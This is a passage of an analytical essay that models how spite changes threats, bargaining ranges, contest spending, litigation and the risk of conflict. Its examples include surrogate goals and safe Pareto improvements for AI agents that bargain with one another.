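A doesn't need an outside enforcer if B's payment changes how A feels about B. With this conditional spite, A's weight must be at least k/h after a refusal and below k/h after a payment. An agent whose weight is 0.5 after a refusal and zero otherwise can make both a credible threat and a credible promise. Vengefulness, which Macé and colleagues distinguish from a general wish to harm others, can take this form if A sees a refusal as a wrong and no longer wants to harm B once B complies.

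If A has no spite until B refuses, the middle zone also has no upper limit. A will accept any payment before then and, once paid, has no reason to do the harm. B can therefore buy off even an A whose spite weight would have risen to 5 if B had refused.

For B to believe A's promise to stop, A's spite must fall further when the threat is more destructive. Suppose the weight A puts on harming B falls from 0.5 to 0.05 when B pays, and carrying out the threat lowers A's own payoff by 1. A harm of 10 would then be worth only 0.5 to A, so B can trust the promise. A harm of 100 would be worth 5, so B can't trust the promise because A would still gain by carrying out the threat.

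Paying can be B's better choice even if B isn't certain that A's spite is conditional. Suppose A will definitely carry out its threat if B refuses, and its spite will end with probability c if B pays. Refusing costs B h, while paying costs R + (1 − c)h on average, so B should pay if c is above R/h. When R is 4, that threshold is 40 percent for a harm of 10 and 4 percent for a harm of 100. This agrees with Pauly's argument that targets will accept a greater risk of being punished anyway when the threatened punishment is more severe.

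Demanding more than B can pay can be disastrous, because B's refusal can turn A against terms it would have accepted earlier. Suppose A demands 6 when B can pay only 4, and the refusal raises A's weight to 1. Harming B by 10 is now worth 9 to A, while an offer of 4 is worth only 8, so A prefers to do the harm even if B offers all it can pay.

A may also stay hostile after B complies if B has angered it in some other way. Pauly recalls Schelling's remark that his children defied him if they saw he was already mad. States face a similar problem when one punishment covers several demands. Pauly argues that South Africa's apartheid government resisted pressure over its nuclear program partly because it expected the sanctions against apartheid to continue whatever it did about the program. He recommends attaching a separate punishment to each demand, so that conceding on one brings some relief.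 Separate punishments help if A has separate grievances, but not if A simply wants B to suffer.

A concession may create a new grievance. A government that admits to a secret weapons program may reveal more than the coercer knew, and the coercer may decide it has been too lenient. In negotiations with Libya, the United States and Britain shared intelligence about Libya's program to show that they would learn little from a confession.

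### How reputation and commitment compare with spite

A selfish threatener may carry out a threat to make its future threats more believable. Let G be the value to A of being known to carry out threats, and let F now be the value of being known to spare targets who comply. A carries out the threat after a refusal if s_A h + G is at least k, and holds back after a payment if s_A h is no more than k + F. Both the threat and the promise are credible when

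k − G ≤ s_A h ≤ k + F

With a cost of 1, a selfish A needs a reputation for carrying out threats worth at least 1 for its threat to be believed. If A's spite weight is 0.3 and the harm is 10, its threat is credible without that reputation, but its promise to stop is credible only if its reputation for restraint is worth at least 2. Cebul and colleagues argue that a state can build a reputation for restraint without weakening its threats. The formula is consistent with this, because F, the value of that reputation, affects only the upper limit.

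Reputation can make A's threats and promises credible only if A expects future dealings and others can see what A does. Spite can make a threat credible even in a secret or final encounter, but A then has little reason to keep its promise to stop.

A threatener can also bind itself in advance. Schelling's examples include signing a contract with a third party and hiring an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. If the threat fails, both sides would like to undo the commitment, so a target who sees a way out of it may not believe the threat. A spiteful A whose weight is above k/h, however, would rather carry out the threat than escape the commitment.

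A binding commitment can cover the promise as well as the threat. Schelling describes a game in which one player has to commit both to punishing defiance, even though the punishment also hurts the punisher, and to showing restraint after compliance. The threat alone fails because the other player would do worse by complying and being exploited than by defying and being punished. Spite of the right strength could replace the commitment to punish, but the first player would still need some way to guarantee restraint.

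Schwarz and Sonin show that a selfish aggressor, A, can sometimes extract payments from B without a commitment, by repeatedly and visibly risking a war that A would never choose to start. If A would lose 1 by starting a war, an action with a 1 percent chance of starting one has an expected loss of only 0.01. A deliberate war would end B's payments, but after the risky action there is a 99 percent chance that B can resume them.

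AI systems may have more ways to make commitments than people do. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) counts changes to an agent's own values as commitments and suggests that tools for examining an AI's internal workings could let others verify such commitments. If that becomes possible, a spiteful AI could show that its spite ends when the other side complies, or it could commit to restraint without changing its spite. Even though the model assumes that every commitment is fully credible, two agents can still come into conflict if they commit to incompatible demands.

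## How to estimate the damage, and whether it can be redirected

The threats considered so far involve a fixed amount of harm. In practice A can often choose how much harm to do, and the two sides in a war or a lawsuit choose how much to spend on it. Spite affects both choices.

### How much harm a threatener chooses

Suppose B has refused a demand, and A can now do any amount of harm h at a cost to itself of h²/2. The first bit of harm costs A almost nothing, and each further bit costs more than the last. Carrying out the threat changes A's utility by

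s_A h − h²/2

When A is doing harm h, a little more harm is worth s_A per unit to A and lowers its own payoff by h per unit, so A stops at h = s_A. If s_A is 0.6, A does 0.6 of harm and loses 0.18 of its own payoff, while a selfish A (s_A = 0) does no harm.

A selfish A does harm only if it has committed to doing so in advance. To make B hand over D, it must commit to a harm of at least D. If it knows how much B minds the harm, it has no reason to commit to more, because it would lose more itself if B refused anyway. A spiteful agent therefore does more harm than a committed selfish agent only if s_A is greater than D. When the demand is 0.3, a spiteful agent with s_A = 0.6 does twice as much harm as a committed selfish agent. When the demand is 0.8, the committed agent does more, though the spiteful agent could not have obtained 0.8, since B would lose only 0.6 by refusing it.

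The gap widens when doing harm requires less sacrifice. If every level of harm requires a tenth of the sacrifice it did before, the agent with a weight of 0.6 does harm of 6, while the bound agent demanding 0.3 still needs only 0.3. If A sacrifices the same amount for each unit of harm and that amount is below s_A, A does all the harm it can.

Spite does not necessarily raise the average damage. When the demand is 0.3 and B refuses, the bound agent's threat destroys 0.3 + 0.045 = 0.345, counting both sides' losses, and the spiteful agent's destroys 0.6 + 0.18 = 0.78. But B loses more by refusing the spiteful agent, so it may refuse less often. If it refuses less than 44 percent as often, the spiteful agent does less damage on average. This may be what Macé and colleagues mean when they caution that spite does not by definition raise the expected costs of conflict. But a selfish agent that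 hasn't bound itself does no damage, so replacing it with a spiteful one can only add to the damage from threats.

### When both sides choose how hard to fight

In the even fight, each side's cost was fixed at 0.2. Suppose instead that A and B choose to spend e_A and e_B on fighting over a prize worth 1, and that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, E. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying. If A resents what B has, the contest is worth

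U_A = (1 + s_A)(e_A/E) − s_A − e_A + s_A e_B

A can't control e_B, so it only has to weigh its chance of winning against its own spending. Each extra unit that A spends raises its chance of winning at the rate e_B/E². A keeps spending until the benefit equals the cost, and so does B:

(1 + s_A)e_B/E² = 1

(1 + s_B)e_A/E² = 1

Solving these for e_B and e_A and adding them together gives

E = (1 + s_A)(1 + s_B)/(2 + s_A + s_B)

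We can now put E in place of c_A + c_B in the formula for the width of the bargaining range:

Width = (1 − s_A s_B)/(2 + s_A + s_B)

| s_A | s_B | Total spending | A's chance of winning | Acceptable shares for A | Width | Width if spending stayed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.44 to 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 to 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
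| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 only | 0 | 0 |

As in Mill and Stäbler's model of lawsuits, heavier fighting partly offsets the narrowing because settling saves more. When A has a weight of 1 and B is selfish, the saving grows by a third, so the range shrinks to 0.33 instead of 0.25. Both ends of the range also move in A's favor, whereas with fixed costs A's spite did not change B's limit. B now expects to do worse in a fight because A spends more, so B will concede more to avoid one.

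The range is wider, but any fight that breaks out is more destructive. Two sides with spite weights of 0.5 destroy 0.75, compared with 0.50 without spite. Average damage would stay the same only if fights became a third less frequent, even though the bargaining range is half as wide as it would be without spite. The widening also depends on the two sides spending the money after talks fail. If they have already bought their weapons, a settlement no longer saves that expense.

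By the formula for E, total spending exceeds the value of the prize when s_A s_B is above 1, which is also when no settlement is possible. *On Interdependent Preferences and Sequential Structures in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Guse, 2010) calls such spending overdissipation and finds that strong spite can produce it. In its model, contestants care about both their own payoff and how it compares with the average, so they behave as if the prize were worth more than it is. With two contestants, A behaves as if the prize were multiplied by 1 + s_A, as in the equations above.

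In Guse's model, comparison with the average makes less difference in larger contests. Ten contestants who care only about their relative payoff each act as if the prize were worth 1.11 times its actual value. Together they spend the whole value of the prize, but ten selfish contestants would spend 90 percent of it. Spending also falls when luck plays a larger role. If a side's chance of winning depends on the square root of its spending, two equally spiteful opponents spend half as much as in the table, and the bargaining range between them is half as wide.

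### Lawsuits between people who dislike each other

Chen and Rodrigues-Neto (2017), in *Emotions in Civil Litigation*, find the same multiplier in a more general model of lawsuits. Their two litigants have the same spite weight, s, and choose how much effort to put into the case. If each side pays its own costs, total spending is 1 + s times what selfish litigants would spend, so it doubles at a weight of 1, as in the table. They prove this for a wide class of rules linking effort to the chance of winning.

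They mention a judge who recalled a divorce in which the husband spent millions to keep his wife from having a painting that sold for less than half a million. In the simple contest, the husband's spite alone can't explain that spending. However spiteful he is, he spends less than 1 + s_B times the value of the prize, where s_B is his wife's spite weight, because he has little need to spend more against an opponent who doesn't fight hard. He would spend four times the painting's price only if her weight were above 3. Otherwise, the painting must have meant more to him than its price, or the case must have involved something the contest leaves out.

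Litigants may also enjoy winning for its own sake. Suppose two otherwise selfish litigants each value a victory in court at an extra 0.5. If each pays their own costs, they spend 0.75 in total and have a bargaining range of 0.25, the same as two litigants with spite weights of 0.5. So in this case we can't use spending or the bargaining range to distinguish spite from enjoyment of winning.

We can tell them apart if the loser has to pay part of the winner's costs. A spiteful litigant then has another reason to spend, since the opponent may get the bill. Chen and Rodrigues-Neto show that spite strengthens such a rule by a factor of 1 + s, on top of its direct effect on spending, while enjoyment of winning does not. If the loser pays 40 percent of the winner's costs, the simple contest gives these results for evenly matched litigants:

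| Motive | Total spending when each side pays its own costs | Total spending when the loser pays 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Money only | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Victory worth an extra 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Spite weight of 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.88 |

Chen and Rodrigues-Neto leave settlement out of their model. Putting these totals into the bargaining-range formula gives the spiteful pair a range of 0.63 under the 40 percent rule, compared with 0.50 for two selfish litigants who pay their own costs. If the spiteful pair fails to settle, however, it spends nearly twice what the case is worth. Chen and Rodrigues-Neto recommend that courts shift a smaller proportion of costs between hostile litigants. With weights of 0.5, a 40 percent rule has the distorting effect of a 60 percent rule.

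Spite doesn't always increase total spending when the loser pays. The stronger litigant, who expects the other side to pay the bill, responds more to spite than the weaker one, and a litigant with very poor prospects may cut spending by more than the other adds. Chen and Rodrigues-Neto rule out such a fall in total spending if the litigants are fairly evenly matched or if the cost of effort rises steeply enough.

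### How surrogate goals redirect a threat

Some researchers hope to make failed bargaining less harmful without changing who concedes what. One approach is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The Center on Long-Term Risk wrote a 2026 research agenda on such changes, partly to limit the damage when AI systems commit to incompatible demands. It considers these changes unusually robust because the parties don't have to agree on what counts as a fair deal.

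A surrogate goal is one way to redirect the damage. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a business owner whose rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless the owner leaves the market. The owner delegates the decision to an AI agent and makes it care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the rival spending $100 on the advertisements. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out this threat, the owner's business is not harmed.

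Oesterheld and colleagues tested ways of giving language models this goal in 101 scenarios. A simple prompt worked poorly, but two other methods worked well. One was further training on examples. In the other, the model identified a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary threat it replaced, and responded to that threat in a fresh context. This translation method had the fewest side effects on other behavior. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. In every scenario, the threatener would also lose the same amount by carrying out either threat, and the tests covered only the target's behavior, not whether a threatener would accept the substitute.

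If A is spiteful, it has an interest in the harm itself, which Oesterheld and colleagues assume the threatener lacks. After a refusal, carrying out the real threat changes A's utility by s_A h − k, while carrying out the surrogate threat changes it by −k. Redirection therefore lowers A's utility by s_A h when the threat is carried out. With a spiteful threatener, surrogate goals lose an advantage that Oesterheld and colleagues claim for them, which is that they don't harm the threatener.

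### What a spiteful threatener would have to be paid

B could compensate A with a payment t whenever A carries out the surrogate threat instead of the real one. If A resents what B has, the payment is worth (1 + s_A)t to A, so A accepts redirection if

t ≥ s_A h/(1 + s_A)

When the harm is 10 and A's weight is 0.3, the least B can pay is 2.31, which leaves it 7.69 better off than suffering the harm. If A's spite is only about damage, the minimum rises to s_A h, or 3.

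A spiteful B also resents what A receives, so it will concede no more than h/(1 + s_B). The two limits are compatible only if s_A s_B is at most 1, the same condition as for dividing a prize. B must also be able to concede enough, so with a concession limit of R, redirection is possible only if s_A is at most R/(h − R). If R is 4, the highest possible s_A is 0.67 for a harm of 10 and 0.042 for a harm of 100. These limits are lower than the 0.83 and 0.052 found earlier for buying off the original threat, because A still has to bear the cost of the surrogate threat. Redirection can therefore help two sides that could have settled but failed to, but not a target that can't concede enough to settle.

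B may still be able to pay A to do less harm. Suppose A places a weight of 0.3 on B's losses, threatens a harm of 100, and can do less harm at the same cost. A payment of 4 is worth 5.2 to A, about as much as it gets from 17 units of harm. B could therefore pay 4 to reduce the harm from 100 to about 83.

Payments for redirection create bad incentives. The minimum payment rises with h, so A has a reason to threaten more harm. A selfish agent also has a reason to pretend to be spiteful. If it can collect 2.31 for carrying out a surrogate threat that costs 1, it profits when its demand is refused. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues in its agenda that agents will join a safe Pareto improvement only if joining doesn't lead others to demand more, and these payments could easily violate that condition. The agreement also needs enforcement, as a direct payment to a spiteful A would.

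### Other ways to make redirection acceptable

The agenda includes a way to compensate a threatener who doubts that the surrogate threat will work. The target can respond to a surrogate threat that costs less to carry out just as it would to the original threat. The agenda doesn't discuss threateners that value the harm itself, but this method could also compensate for very mild spite. If A has a spite weight of 0.05 and can do harm of 10 at a cost of 1, it gets 0.5 of satisfaction from the harm, so a surrogate threat that costs 0.5 would suit it just as well. At a weight of 0.1, the satisfaction covers the whole cost, and A would accept only a surrogate threat that costs nothing. Above that weight, A would refuse even that. The method therefore works only for agents whose spite is too weak to make their threats credible by itself.

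B could instead steer A toward the surrogate by making real threats less likely to succeed, an option Oesterheld and colleagues mention. Suppose A has a weight of 0.2 and demands 3, with the same harm of 10 and cost of 1, and B gives in to surrogate threats 90 percent of the time. A then prefers the surrogate threat only if B gives in to real threats less than about 82 percent of the time, or about 74 percent if A's weight is 0.3. B loses nothing extra if A switches, but if A makes a real threat anyway, B is more likely to suffer the harm.

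A may lose nothing from redirection if A wants to frustrate the AI agent that it is bargaining with. An agent with a surrogate goal prefers that A not burn its money, so burning it frustrates the agent. The agenda gives counting coup, a practice in Plains Indian warfare in which a warrior won honor by touching an enemy and getting away, as a possible historical precedent for safe Pareto improvements. Counting coup could satisfy someone who wanted to humiliate an enemy, but not someone who wanted the enemy dead. Similarly, a rival who wants to ruin the business owner gains nothing by frustrating the owner's AI agent.

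Simulated conflict is the agenda's other main example. The parties bargain as usual, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In the even fight with fixed costs, the simulation saves each side 0.2, so A prefers it if A's weight is below 1. Simulation is more attractive in the contest with variable spending, because the more spiteful side spends more and therefore saves more. If A has a weight of 1.5 and B is selfish, A spends 0.51 in a real fight and B spends 0.20. The simulation saves A 0.51, and A gives up only 0.31 in satisfaction from B's losses. If the simulation reproduces the real odds, both sides prefer it whenever s_A s_B is below 1.

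Another approach keeps the players' losses but lets someone else gain from them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, consider players who first play a symbolic version of their game and commit to act on its result. One of their examples is Chicken, in which two players can each dare or swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each, and if both dare, they get −9 each. When both dare in the symbolic game, they instead choose a real outcome worth 6 in total and pay 24 to an outsider, which still leaves each with −9. In return, the outsider pays them a fixed price in advance. An outsider who thinks there is a 1 in 36 chance that both will dare would pay up to 0.67.

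This suits a spiteful player better than a surrogate goal does, because the opponent actually loses. A gives up none of its satisfaction and needs only s_A/(1 + s_A) or more of the advance payment to offset its dislike of B's share. But B has to pay the outsider as much as it would have lost from the harm, and if it could raise that much money, it could have offered it to A.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that such a scheme exists in almost every game, provided an outsider is willing to pay for the chance of a bad outcome. The exceptions are essentially games in which the players' utilities always add up to the same total, and strong mutual spite can turn an ordinary game into one of these. If both players in Chicken have a spite weight of 1, each cares only about the gap between their payoffs. That gap is zero whether they both crash or both swerve, so they gain nothing by avoiding the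 crash. The outsider's money doesn't help, because an equal split leaves the gap unchanged and any other split makes one player worse off.

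## How to estimate the chance of a fight when costs or spite are hidden

The parties may fail to settle even when a bargaining range makes a settlement possible. If A knew the most B would concede, A could demand that much and B would agree. But that limit depends on B's cost of fighting and B's spite, and A often has to guess at both. A higher demand gives A more if B accepts it, but it also makes B more likely to refuse. Powell (2006) calls this a risk-return trade-off.

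In Fearon's version, A seizes part of the disputed territory and B then decides whether to fight. Fearon showed that if A can't learn B's costs, and A's own costs are not too large, A's best option is usually to seize enough to create some risk of war. This is true even if the two sides agree about who would probably win.

### How a selfish side chooses its demand

The fight is still even, but A now doesn't know B's cost. Fighting still costs A 0.2, while B's cost is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 0.4 (a uniform distribution). A makes one demand, x, and if B refuses, they fight.

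Let y = x − 0.5 be the amount by which A's demand exceeds its chance of winning. A selfish B accepts if a fight would cost it at least y, so it refuses with probability y/0.4. If B accepts, A is better off than in a fight by y + 0.2. A's expected gain from making the demand is therefore

(y + 0.2)(1 − y/0.4)

This is zero at y = −0.2 and y = 0.4, and it peaks halfway, at y = 0.1. A therefore demands 0.60, and the chance of a fight is 25 percent. B would always accept a demand of 0.50, but demanding 0.60 gives A 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.525 on average, so A takes the risk. If A's cost of fighting were 0.4 or more, A would demand 0.50 instead.

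### When the side making the demand is spiteful

Now suppose A resents what B has, with a weight of s_A. Settling with a B whose cost is c_B is better for A than fighting by

(1 + s_A)y + 0.2 − s_A c_B

If A raises its demand slightly, every B that still accepts hands over a little more, and each extra unit is worth 1 + s_A to A. But a B whose cost is exactly y now refuses. Substituting c_B = y into the expression above gives A a loss of y + 0.2 from that refusal, which does not depend on s_A. This B was indifferent between accepting and fighting, so the fight leaves it no worse off than the settlement would have and gives a spiteful A no extra satisfaction. Spite therefore increases A's gain from a higher demand without reducing its loss from an additional refusal.

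A stops raising its demand when the two effects balance:

(1 + s_A)(0.4 − y) = y + 0.2

Solving for y and dividing by 0.4 gives

Chance of a fight = (1 + s_A − c_A/0.4)/(2 + s_A)

As A's spite weight s_A rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1, A's demand rises from 0.60 to 0.66 to 0.70, and the chance of a fight rises from 25 to 40 to 50 percent. As s_A grows further, the chance approaches 100 percent, even though a settlement would always be possible if A knew B's cost. If fighting costs A 0.4, a selfish A makes the safe demand and there is no risk of a fight, but an A with a spite weight of 0.5 accepts a 20 percent chance of one.

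If A's spite is only about damage, the same steps give a chance of a fight of (1 − c_A/0.4)/(2 − s_A). This is 33 percent when the weight s_A is 0.5 and 50 percent when it is 1. At 1.5 a fight is certain, although A could settle with almost any B whose cost it knew. This happens because the Bs most willing to accept a demand are those a fight would hurt most, and A would most like to fight them.

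These percentages depend on the uniform distribution. With other distributions, if A resents what B has, more spite never lowers A's demand, but the chance of a fight may change in jumps. Suppose B's cost is either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal probability. A selfish A demands 0.60, which B always accepts. Once A's spite weight passes 0.5, A demands 0.80 and fights half the time.

### When the side receiving the demand is spiteful

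A spiteful B insists on s_B/(1 + s_B) of whatever a settlement saves, which leaves A with 1/(1 + s_B) of it. Suppose A is selfish, knows B's spite weight, and sets its demand so that B accepts if its cost is at least t. A's expected gain is then

[(t + c_A)/(1 + s_B)] × (chance that c_B is at least t)

B's spite divides the whole expression by a constant, so the best t for A is still 0.1 and the chance of a fight is still 25 percent. With s_B = 0.5, A's gain from a settlement is 0.3/1.5 = 0.20. A adds this to the 0.30 it expects from fighting, so it demands 0.50 instead of 0.60.

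The 25 percent figure depends on the uniform distribution, but the chance of a fight does not change with B's attitude under any distribution of costs. This is because A anticipates B's attitude and asks for less. Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, reports a different result from an older model of lawsuits by Cooter, Marks and Mnookin, which Powell describes as nonstrategic. In that model, anything that makes a trial more attractive to one litigant makes settlement less likely.

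It also limits Clifton's argument that a narrower bargaining range makes hidden information more dangerous. B's spite takes away a third of the bargaining range in this example without making a fight any more likely. His argument does hold if A is spiteful too. A spiteful B will refuse a demand even when refusing lowers its own material payoff, and this gives a spiteful A a loss to enjoy. If both weights are known, A's best t satisfies

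(1 + s_A)(0.4 − t) = (1 − s_A s_B)(t + 0.2)

With weights of 0.5 on both sides, t is 0.2 and the chance of a fight is 50 percent, compared with 40 percent for the same A and a selfish B.

The risk of a fight rises most when A underestimates B's spite. If A wrongly thinks that B has no spite, it demands 0.60. If B's spite weight is actually 0.5, B will let A have at most 0.5 + (c_B − 0.1)/1.5, so it accepts 0.60 only if its cost is at least 0.25. The chance that B refuses is therefore 0.25/0.4, or 62.5 percent. If B's weight were 1, it would refuse whatever its cost. Other distributions give different percentages, but overlooking B's spite never makes a fight less likely than A expects.

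| Case | A's demand | Chance of a fight | Average loss to both sides combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side is spiteful | 0.60 | 25% | 0.06 |
| A has a weight of 0.5 | 0.66 | 40% | 0.11 |
| A has a weight of 1 | 0.70 | 50% | 0.15 |
| B has a weight of 0.5, and A knows it | 0.50 | 25% | 0.06 |
| B has a weight of 0.5, but A thinks B is selfish | 0.60 | 62.5% | 0.20 |
| Both have a weight of 0.5, and A knows B's | 0.57 | 50% | 0.15 |

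The last column is the chance of a fight multiplied by the average damage per fight. Damage per fight rises with the chance because the types of B that would lose very little are the first to refuse, and higher demands or stronger spite lead types that would lose more to refuse too.

If A makes the opposite mistake and treats a selfish B as spiteful, it demands 0.50. B always accepts, so there is no fight, but A gives up part of the prize.

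A may also know that some opponents are spiteful without knowing which. Suppose half of them have a weight of 0.5 and the rest are selfish. A's best demand is then 0.54, which selfish B's refuse 10 percent of the time and spiteful ones 40 percent, so the average chance of a fight is still 25 percent. That average would be the same for any other mix of these two types, as long as A knew the proportions. Hidden spite therefore raises the overall risk in this example only if A underestimates how common it is, though this result depends on the uniform distribution.

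### Why B can't simply tell A

A spiteful B that is mistaken for a selfish agent can't correct the mistake just by saying it is spiteful, because a selfish B would say the same thing, which could lower A's demand from 0.60 to 0.50. In Fearon's model, an announcement that doesn't itself lower B's payoff leaves the risk of war unchanged, since every B would make whichever announcement led to the smallest grab.

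An announcement can carry information if it is costly to make. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and creating a political penalty at home for backing down. These show that a state is willing to fight, but not whether spite is the reason. To prove spite, B could, for example, give up 0.12 to inflict a loss of 0.24 on A. A selfish B would not imitate this, because being thought spiteful gains it at most 0.10, while a B that puts a weight of 0.5 on A's losses breaks even on the harm alone. But the demonstration destroys 0.36 in total, more than the roughly 0.33 that the average fight in the mistaken case destroys.

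Proof of B's costs would work better than a costly signal. If a selfish B could prove what a fight would cost it, A could demand slightly less than 0.5 + c_B and B would accept. Only Bs with costs below 0.1 would need to prove them, and they have a reason to, because they would otherwise refuse a demand of 0.60. A can keep demanding 0.60 from the others, who all accept. This removes every fight in the selfish case, and it also works if A is spiteful, because A still prefers each of these settlements to fighting.

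Clifton considers whether advanced AI systems could provide this kind of proof, for example by letting opponents inspect copies of them. But he says that building systems others can inspect may take time that a competitor can't spare, and that a complex system's behavior in a conflict may be too complicated to summarize or verify. Full disclosure can also expose a weakness or a secret technology. To avoid this, the copies could examine each other and report only what the parties need to reach a deal. He also warns that a small improvement in the ability to disclose could make conflict worse, even if perfect disclosure would prevent it.

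*A high-level model of AI bargaining* leaves out private information. Its author accepts that private information will exist but does not expect it to change the main conclusions about the most promising remedies, such as safe Pareto improvements. This expectation is less secure when some agents are spiteful, because selfish threateners can claim the payments meant for spiteful ones if spite weights are hidden.

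### When hidden malice leads to more settlements

In the running example, the side that lacks information makes the demand. B's cost and spite then matter only through the largest share that B will concede. It is more complicated if the informed side makes the demand, because the other side has to consider what the demand reveals.

Guha and Lavie analyze a lawsuit of this kind. Only the plaintiff knows how much it would win at trial and whether it is malicious. The plaintiff demands a sum, and if the defendant refuses, they go to trial. In their simplest example, half the plaintiffs would win 30 and half would win 55. A trial costs the plaintiff 30 and the defendant 20. Half of each group are malicious and gain μ for every dollar the defendant loses.

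Suppose first that nobody is malicious. A trial against a plaintiff with a weak case would cost the defendant 30 + 20 = 50, so that plaintiff can demand 50 and be sure of getting it. A plaintiff with a strong case demands 55 + 20 = 75. If the defendant always paid 75, plaintiffs with weak cases would demand it too. The defendant therefore has to refuse often enough to discourage them. A weak case is worth 30 − 30 = 0 to the plaintiff at trial, so if the defendant accepts a fraction a of the high demands, bluffing is worth 75a. Honesty is worth 50, so the bluff stops paying when a is 2/3. (One sentence in the paper calls this the share that goes to trial, but the equations show that it is the share accepted.)

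A malicious plaintiff has less to fear from a refusal. A trial over a weak case is worth 30(1 + μ) + 20μ − 30 = 50μ to it, because it enjoys what the defendant loses. Honesty and bluffing are now equally good when

50(1 + μ) = 75(1 + μ)a + 50μ(1 − a)

which gives a = 2/(3 + μ). The defendant can accept only 57 percent of high demands if μ is 0.5, and half of them if μ is 1.

If malice is hidden, the defendant has to apply this lower rate to everyone who demands 75. This hurts plaintiffs with strong cases and no malice, who go to trial more often and don't enjoy the defendant's losses there. Demanding 75 is worth 58.3 to them when the defendant accepts two-thirds of high demands, but 53.6 when μ is 0.5 and 50 when μ is 1. At that point they do just as well by demanding 50, which the defendant always pays. Guha and Lavie call making the lower demand reverse mimicking, because plaintiffs with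 strong cases pose as plaintiffs with weak ones.

Once μ is above 1, everyone except the malicious plaintiffs with strong cases makes the same low demand. A third of this group has a strong case, so a trial against one of its members would cost the defendant 58.3 on average, and the low demand can rise to that amount. The general formulas in the paper's appendix then give these results:

| Malice (μ) | Cases that go to trial if the defendant can see malice | Cases that go to trial if malice is hidden |
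|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 21% |
| 2 | 23% | 10% |

Compared with a world where nobody is malicious, mild hidden malice makes trials somewhat more common, but strong hidden malice makes them much rarer. The defendant usually gains as well, while plaintiffs with strong cases and no malice lose.

Guha and Lavie also let the plaintiff's winnings take any value from 30 upwards. If malice is visible, each plaintiff demands its winnings plus 20, and the defendant accepts a demand of S from a malicious plaintiff with probability

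e^((1 + μ)(1 − S/50))

where 50 is the total cost of a trial. For other plaintiffs, μ is zero and the probability is higher. If malice is hidden, plaintiffs without malice again lower their demands. When μ is 0.5 and nobody's winnings exceed 46.7, all of them demand 50 and settle. With winnings spread evenly over that range, the formulas put the settlement rate at 89 percent, compared with 82 percent if malice is visible.

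This pattern breaks down if some plaintiffs have stronger cases than that. The defendant can then end up paying demands of 50 and rejecting all higher ones. For winnings spread evenly from 30 to 80, Guha and Lavie report that hiding malice raises the settlement rate from 57.5 percent to two-thirds. The second figure looks too low, because they assume that malicious plaintiffs prefer a trial if they would win more than 46.7, which treats a settlement of 50 as worth only 50 to them. By the paper's own definition it is worth 75, which raises the cutoff to 63.3 and the settlement rate to 83 percent. Hiding malice could still lower the rate if most plaintiffs had cases strong enough to go to trial, because the defendant would then reject demands that it would sometimes accept if malice were visible.

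Guha and Lavie do not claim that the outcomes they describe are the only possible ones. They also assume that malicious plaintiffs have cases as strong as everyone else's. If plaintiffs without malice had stronger cases, weak cases could be more likely to reach trial than strong ones, and lawyers who infer the merits of disputes from the cases that courts hear would be wrong.

The effect also arises without malice, whenever some plaintiffs mind a trial less than others for reasons that don't affect the verdict. If a trial cost some plaintiffs 5 instead of 30, the defendant would have to reject half of the high demands, just as it does when μ is 1. The experiments that Guha and Lavie cite in their favor are therefore suggestive at best. People in those experiments rejected more demands than standard theory predicts and asked for less than they could have. Hidden malice could explain both results,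 but so could other hidden differences in how people feel about a trial.

The result holds only if the informed side has some control over the offer. If the defendant makes a single final offer, the plaintiff's malice and damages again combine into one number, the least the plaintiff will accept, and the plaintiff makes no demand that could be lowered.

### Near-equal splits and repeated offers

Hidden spite can also push the parties toward an equal division. Lopomo and Ok (2001), in *Bargaining, Interdependence, and the Rationality of Fair Division*, study two players who have negatively interdependent preferences and don't know how strong the other's are. In the ultimatum game, and in a version where the responder can make one counteroffer, their model predicts outcomes that experimenters regularly see and standard theory rules out: players sometimes fail to agree, they often divide the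 money almost equally, and responders who reject an offer sometimes propose a deal that would pay them less.

A simple calculation shows how hidden spite can produce both fair offers and refusals. By the ratio condition, a responder with a weight of s accepts a fraction r of the money if s is at most r/(1 − r). Suppose the proposer is selfish and thinks that s is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. By offering r, it expects to keep

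(1 − r) × r/(1 − r) = r

for any r up to one half. The more it offers, the more it expects to keep, so it offers half. If low weights are more common, the proposer takes a risk. For example, if the chance that the responder's weight is below s is s^0.4, half of all responders have weights below 0.18. The best offer is then 40 percent of the money, and responders refuse it 15 percent of the time.

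The puzzling counteroffers make sense because a spiteful responder also cares about what the proposer gets. Suppose she turns down $2 out of $10, the sum shrinks to $3, and she proposes $1.50 each. She gives up $0.50 to reduce the proposer's share by $6.50, which is worth it to her if she values each dollar the proposer loses at more than 1/13 of a dollar of her own.

Lopomo and Ok's strongest result is that when bargaining has no fixed end, the players agree on almost equal shares almost immediately. This happens because of the Coase property, named after the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a seller who can always cut the price later will find it hard to charge much now.

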